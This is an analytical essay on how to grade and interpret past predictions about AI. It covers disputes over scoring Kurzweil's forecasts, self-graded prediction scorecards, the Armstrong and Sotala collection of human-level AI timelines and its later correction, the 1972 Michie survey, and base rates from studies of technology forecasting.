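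Luu's second objection was to pooling the ratings for all the statements. He pointed out that 12% of ratings being "true" doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions were true. All the raters could have agreed that the same one statement in eight was true, or one rater in eight could have called every statement true while the rest called none true, leaving no statement with a majority. Karnofsky made this mistake when he wrote that 52% of the predictions for 2019 were flatly false, since 52% was the share of ratings.

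Luu also thought the pooled figures were meaningless because raters could skip statements, which gave some statements and some raters more weight than others. This was a serious problem in the assessment for 2009, which by his count had only 506 ratings, or about three per statement. The problem was much smaller in the assessment for 2019, where the 24 people who rated everything supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 ratings. Armstrong found that leaving out the four raters with gaps made no difference to the results.

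Finally, Luu doubted the raters themselves, many of whom came from the discussion site LessWrong, where he had seen readers vote for comments he thought obviously wrong. The replies to this were fairly strong. The raters weren't a random sample of the people who write or vote for such comments, and nearly half of them had given their names, so anyone could judge them by their other work. Luu's example was also poor. It was a comment with five votes about why few cars have six doors, and several people who looked it up thought it might be right.

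Karnofsky and Luu had a similar dispute about science-fiction writers' predictions. Karnofsky had commissioned Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov and two others. The graders found 23 of Asimov's predictions correct and 29 incorrect, and put 14 in a category for ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left those 14 out, which gives Asimov a success rate of 44%. Luu would leave out the ambiguous ones but count near misses as misses. If all 14 were near misses, Asimov's rate would fall to 35%.

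### Three, six or fourteen

Luu tried to improve on the pooled votes for 2019 by averaging the ratings for each statement. Only three of the 105 statements had a mean below 1.5, which rounds to "true", so he concluded that Kurzweil's accuracy was about 3%, not 12%. The critic of his review then tried other rules on the same ratings.

| A statement counts as true if | Statements | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
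| its mean rating is below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| its median rating is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| its mean rating is below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| its most frequent rating is "true" | 14 | 13% |

The counts stayed the same when the critic removed nine raters who had left many statements blank.

Under Luu's rule, a few raters can overrule the rest. If 30 of 34 raters call a statement true and four call it false, the mean is 1.47 and the statement counts as true. If one more rater switches to "false", the mean rises to 1.59 and the statement no longer counts as true. The rule also makes it hard for a statement to count as false. By Luu's figures, only 32 of the 105 statements had a mean of 4.5 or more, and 70 fell in between. Anyone who quotes the 3% that counted as true should therefore also quote the 30% that were clearly false.

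Using the most frequent rating has the opposite weakness. In the invented ratings for cochlear implants, "true" comes first with only 14 of 34 votes. The median is the best of these rules for a simple count, because it requires about half the raters or more to say "true". But the count still depends on the raters' judgment. The critic agreed with eight of the 14 statements in the last row, and thought five or six of those were more than trivial.

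Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 do badly under all of these rules. Karnofsky reads them more generously than Luu does, but he also found them "much worse" than the ones for 2009. The choice of rule matters more for the 2009 predictions, because the true and false totals were nearly equal and which is larger depends on how a grader counts "weakly true".

### Grading oneself

Kurzweil graded his own predictions after the results were in, using rules he explained as he went along, while other forecasters publish their rules first. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each is supposed to name an event, a threshold and a deadline. The next edition keeps the original wording and grades each prediction as a hit, partial or miss, with a one-line reason. A partial prediction was right in direction but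 failed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved.

Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials count as half.

The report is stricter than Kurzweil about late predictions. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss a year later, and kept the grade after chips became central to American export controls in 2022. A prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model also stayed a miss after it came true. Kurzweil might have called both "essentially correct". He argued that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, his forecast of 2029 will have been essentially correct, even though he will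 have lost a $20,000 bet on it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also set deadlines, some as late as 2050, for the predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that he published on January 1, 2018. He first graded them exactly a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), and planned to do so every year. A fixed grading date prevents a forecaster from choosing a favorable time to grade. But every scorecard before 2050 is interim, and the predictions that have already come due may not be typical of the rest.

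Brooks and the State of AI Report still grade their own predictions, as *AI 2027* did. Outside graders are often harsher. Luu mentions a futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10, while most people discussing his list online gave him 0 or 1. But the software engineer Steve Yegge, whose 2004 predictions Luu scored at 4.5 out of 9, thought readers had been too generous to him. Luu says Yegge would have scored 7 or 8 by the loose standards people often apply to futurists.

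Outsiders grading the State of AI Report's predictions would have most room to disagree about the partials. If they counted all 13 as misses, the success rate would be 48%, and if they counted them all as hits, it would be 67%. The range is much wider for the latest set alone, which had 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, so its rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The report tells readers to treat its partials "with appropriate suspicion". Outsiders might also overturn some hits, but that should be harder when the prediction named a threshold. If they downgraded five of the 33 hits to partials, the rate with half credit for partials would fall only from 57% to 54%.

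### Safeguards

For Kurzweil's book, settling the rules in advance would mean publishing the list of separate statements, deciding how late a prediction can come true and still count, and defining words like "common" with a number. If "common" meant at least a fifth of all chips sold, for instance, nobody would have needed to argue about image sensors. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be the same whether or not the grader liked the forecaster.

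Raters shouldn't know whose predictions they are judging. Armstrong recruited raters in 2020 with a post called *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, so they all knew. Some raters would recognize Kurzweil's more famous predictions anyway, but whoever runs the assessment could make this harder by mixing in predictions that other people made around 1999. Those would also provide a baseline for Kurzweil's accuracy. Armstrong thought that getting even 30% right was much better than chance, but when a commenter on his post asked what the chance rate was, the answer was that this was a "subjective impression".

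Raters' verdicts also depend on which facts they know. The reader who rated Armstrong's ten predictions was going to mark one false, but changed the verdict after following a link to a news article about products that did what Kurzweil had described. A commenter suggested showing raters Kurzweil's own arguments to see how many would change their minds. Collecting ratings both before and after raters see the arguments would be best, because a persuasive forecaster can also talk people out of a correct verdict.

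The grader should then publish the disagreements along with the result. Armstrong released every rating, so other people could recount them. According to Karnofsky, Arb Research went further, offering readers $5 for each spreadsheet entry it changed because of their corrections and promising to publish the criticisms it rejected. When raters split as they did over cochlear implants, noting that they read "widely used" differently is more useful than reporting an average of 2.5.

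Partly correct predictions, like unscorable ones, belong in their own column. "33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses" is only slightly longer than "57%", and it lets readers who think partials deserve no credit calculate their own figure. If Kurzweil had reported only that he was 86% right, readers couldn't have known that 8 of those percentage points were for things that hadn't happened yet.

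## What do collections of past predictions show?

Kurzweil's score covers only his own predictions, but people who cite old predictions usually want to draw a conclusion about the whole field. They argue that if AI forecasters have nearly always been wrong, we should discount what forecasters say now. This argument depends on a failure rate, which most collections of predictions can't provide.

### Lists of failures

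Keenable's list contains 23 AI predictions, all chosen because they missed their deadlines. The list would look the same whether forecasters had made 30 AI predictions in total or 3,000, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some predictions are more likely than others to be made, remembered or collected.

A list of missed deadlines also leaves out most sceptics, however wrong they were. If someone predicts that AI won't write decent essays before 2050 and it first writes them in 2023, the prediction is just as wrong as one that it would by 2010, but it doesn't count as a missed deadline.

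A collector can avoid both problems by choosing predictions without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every dated prediction in one journal. Forecasts of human-level AI would still be hard to use, because they are all about one event, and every forecast that comes due before the event fails. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, then at the end of 2031 people who predicted 1978 and people who predicted 2030 will all have been wrong. The failure rate among forecasts that have come due will be 100%, however good the forecasters were as a group.

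### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed a much broader collection of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had found them by searching the literature from 1950 onward. Of these predictions, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, meaning a machine whose thinking is comparable to a person's.

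Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the stated year if the predictor gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a survey. Some predictions were about partial AI or superintelligence, and he used those dates unchanged.

The resulting dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them had to be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. One is that people always predict AI will arrive in about twenty years, which lets researchers claim their work will matter soon without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers. The other is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death.

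They found weak evidence for the first belief. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). That is a noticeable cluster, but about two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside it. Armstrong's use of midpoints may have created part of the cluster, since a prediction of AI "within forty years" could be counted as a prediction of twenty years.

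The data give little support to the second belief, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which re-examined an edited version of the collection, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was. If the belief were right, a 70-year-old would predict AI much sooner than a 30-year-old would.

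Even a forecaster who always said "twenty years" might not be biased. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work that people can schedule, from progress by insight, which they can't. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs one new idea and that each year has a 3.4% chance of producing it. The median wait is then twenty years, and if ten years pass without the idea, the median wait from that point is still twenty years. But at 3.4% a year, there is only a one-in-eight chance that the idea takes more than sixty years, so after that long without it, the forecaster should suspect that the true chance is lower.

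### A misread column

The most damaging finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning roughly an expert's intuition rather than a model or an argument.

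Several people, including Kurzweil, Good and Brooks, therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was listed as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because they had made their data public.

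Armstrong then redid part of the analysis with people sorted by occupation. "AGI researchers" here are those who were trying to build general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they differ. The claim that "AI experts always predict twenty years" fits about half of the AGI researchers and about a quarter of the other AI researchers.

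Armstrong and Sotala also found that current predictions looked like the 15 that had already failed, and thought both probably suffered from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the failed predictions were bound to have short horizons, whatever their reasoning. For example, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 22 years away.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, examined five cases closely, including the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism and Kurzweil's book. According to Armstrong's announcement of the paper, its lessons included that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. Five famous cases can illustrate these errors but can't show how common they are.

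### Who makes predictions in public?

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, surveys, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added a few that were missing. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. AI Impacts also looked for the year from which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median of those years was 2037. Both readings can mislead. For example, a person who says that AI will certainly exist by the year 3000 may expect it much sooner.

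AI Impacts then compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. In seven comparisons, the survey's median was later three times (by 7, 11 and 23 years), two years earlier once, and within the expected range three times. AI Impacts estimates the overall difference at roughly a decade, but calls the comparison a ballpark estimate. People who predict a startling date have more reason to publish it, while surveys also reach people who would never have published their forecasts.

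Optimism may also influence who becomes an expert, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it. AGI researchers' statements since 2000 imply a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that choosing an optimistic group moves the median about two decades earlier, and that using public statements instead of surveys moves it by less than one decade.

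The comparisons show only that people who speak in public don't represent everyone in the field, not which group is closer to the truth. They therefore don't justify adding ten or twenty years to any public forecast. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the AGI researchers' median will turn out to be excellent, and adding those years would have made it worse.

### The 1972 survey

The difference between public statements and private opinion matters most for the early years of AI, because the famous failed predictions date from then. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection put AI less than thirty years away. The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the following year, gives a different impression. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, lists how many respondents chose each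 answer when asked about AI at the level of an adult human.

| Years until human-level AI | Respondents | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | |
| 10 | 1 | Date passed in 1982 |
| 20 | 16 | Date passed in 1992 |
| 50 | 20 | Date passed in 2022 |
| More than 50 | 26 | Not shown wrong |

The largest group, 26 of the 63 people listed (41%; Muehlhauser gives 42%), expected to wait more than fifty years. When Grace (2015) looked at the survey in *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three-quarters of the respondents hadn't yet been shown wrong. Since 2022 that share has been about two-fifths, so most of the respondents were too optimistic, though far less so than the well-known quotations suggest.

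The survey has limits too. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives few details about the method, and that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. The poll also came near the end of the most optimistic period, after some early disappointments, and the same people might have given earlier dates if asked in 1962.

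Armstrong and Sotala count a survey as one prediction, so the views of all 67 scientists would carry the same weight as Darrach's magazine article. Earlier sceptics are even harder to find in collections. Muehlhauser points out that most early AI publications don't mention how fast the field would advance. He suspects researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

### How many tests is 65 predictions?

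Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Predictions |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Others | 19 |

(He gives 29 for the last group, but that must be a slip, because the total is 65.)

The first three groups made about 70% of the predictions. The futurists talked on the same mailing lists, and Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a site created by MIRI, which also commissioned the collection. Muehlhauser thinks that people with different contacts, such as in the machine learning community, might have found quite different predictions.

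People who share ideas also tend to share mistakes, which makes their predictions less informative than the same number of independent ones. A standard formula shows how much less. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. If r were 0.5 for the 18 futurists, they would be worth 18/9.5, or about two independent forecasters. Even if r were only 0.1, they would be worth about seven. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

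The same caution applies to the six early predictions, which may not be independent. AI Impacts calculates that all six would fall below the collection's median of thirty years by chance only 1.6% of the time, the same probability as six heads in a row, but this assumes independence. If the six amounted to only three independent opinions, the probability would be 12.5%. The early predictions were probably still unusually optimistic, but they are weaker evidence of a pattern than six independent predictions would be.

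The collection also casts doubt on the idea that researchers have promised human-level AI continuously since the 1950s. It has only three predictions from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain's. There was a second wave of excitement in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concludes that it was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. Some of these worked. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Others disappointed their buyers, but that isn't a failed forecast of human-level AI. (Muehlhauser came across other predictions that the collection had missed, so the gap may partly reflect the search.)

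### Forecasts of other technologies

Since human-level AI is a single event, some people look at how often technology forecasts in general have failed. Studies have found very different failure rates.

In 2002, Richard Albright published a study of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that threshold. The judges rated "pervasive business use of computers" well and human hibernation poorly.

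Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90–95% of the list to come true, which would make them badly overconfident. Their wording leaves some doubt, but they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations with chances of up to about 83%, so they presumably thought the main list was more likely than that.

The other two studies are one by Fye and colleagues (2013) and Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), which also summarizes Fye's results.

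| Study | Forecasts | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | The judges' average is "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Technology events with a predicted year | The event comes within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | The same | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020, from the 1990s | A tested system exists, is on sale or is in use, even experimentally, in any country | 76%, with partial credit |

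Military forecasters appear to have been five times as accurate as others at long range, but much of the difference could come from the rules for judging forecasts. For example, a 1996 forecast of a technology for 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so Fye's rule allows an error of about seven years either way.

| The technology first appears in | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
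| 2008 | Wrong: too early | Right |
| 2016 | Right | Right |
| 2025 | Right | Wrong, or partly right |

Fye's rule tests whether the forecaster got the timing right, while Kott and Perconti's rule tests only whether the technology had arrived by the deadline. A forecaster could therefore do well under Kott and Perconti's rule by predicting things that were nearly ready.

Several of Kott and Perconti's other choices also affected the score. They left out forecasts that were too vague to grade, which probably raised it. They also reworded "it is possible, if research succeeds" as "will be available", which was harsh on careful forecasters. The score rises to 81% if every forecast that was at least half right counts as a success, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising area of research. Kott and Perconti worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and their ten graders were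 senior Army scientists, so they all had some interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful for planning research.

None of these figures counts technologies that appeared but that no one on the list had predicted, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation. An author who predicted ten new weapons could score 100% even after missing the one that decided the next war.

Forecasts about information technology did best. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies such as sensors and cyberwarfare, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armor. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts accurate, and fewer than half of the rest. Albright attributed this to a steady trend toward cheaper and more capable computing, which was already visible in 1967. Such a trend helps greatly in forecasting the price of a computer,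 but the same success may not carry over to human-level AI, because forecasters also have to guess how much computing it will take and whether it needs new ideas.

The base rates in these studies range from 14% to about 80%, and the studies don't show which one applies to AI.

### Why long records teach so little

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from such studies how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, but he gave seven reasons why he couldn't in his report for Open Philanthropy. Earlier sections covered four of them: old forecasts are often vague, hard to check against data, given without a confidence level, and impossible to compare with a simple method. The other three concern the forecasters and their circumstances.

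Many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies went back to check the forecasts. It is also hard to learn why some forecasters did better than others, because hardly any studies randomly assigned people to different methods. A track record from one setting may not apply to another. For example, a forecaster who has trained with scored practice questions may do better than experts who never had feedback.

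To get better evidence, Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the researchers behind Fye's study. The follow-up graded the timing of the Canadian employment forecast, and even of forecasts that something wouldn't happen. One forecaster, for example, had said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That forecast predicts no event that could come early or late, yet the analysts recorded many forecasts like it as having no timing error.

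Tetlock's long study of political experts avoids most of these problems. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy declined less on longer forecasts than he had expected, although people often cite the study as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two years and about 16 points on longer forecasts. The longer forecasts also explained somewhat less of the variation in outcomes, about 13% instead of 16%. Most of them were for only three to five years, so they can't settle how well anyone predicts events decades away.

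### Too early in the 1960s, too late in the 2020s

The early failures do justify some doubt, because they show that leading researchers can be wrong by decades about human-level AI. A famous name isn't enough reason to accept a date. Many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, so they saw progress in chess as progress toward AI in general. A forecaster who extrapolates from coding tests or mathematics problems today may be making the same mistake, and should explain why success on those tasks will carry over to others.

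Simon's forecast failed because machines couldn't do most human work in 1980. That failure is little evidence about a forecast based on what machines can do in 2026. A critic who wants to discount the new forecast because of Simon's error has to show that both rely on the same kind of reasoning.

Recent forecasts have often erred in the opposite direction. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve on several benchmarks, and a panel of experts seems to have done the same in 2026. These results are a good reason to raise similar benchmark forecasts for the next year or two. They are weaker evidence that forecasts of human-level AI are too late, because machines can excel at a test, or at a game like chess, long before they can do everything people do.

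Forecasters' changes of mind are even weaker evidence. AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. The shift shows that opinion is unstable, but not that the older date was wrong, since neither date has arrived and the researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues also say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration.

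The two sets of errors don't cancel out, because they concern different events over different periods. Both are reasons to be less certain, which was also Armstrong and Sotala's main recommendation. But being less certain doesn't require predicting a later date. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2040 for human-level AI, with a 10% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2050. After reading about past errors, she keeps the median but widens the range, to 20% by 2032 and 80% by 2050. This doubles her probability that it arrives after 2050, but also her probability that it arrives by 2032. To justify a later median, she would need evidence that forecasts like hers tend to be too early, which the collections don't provide.
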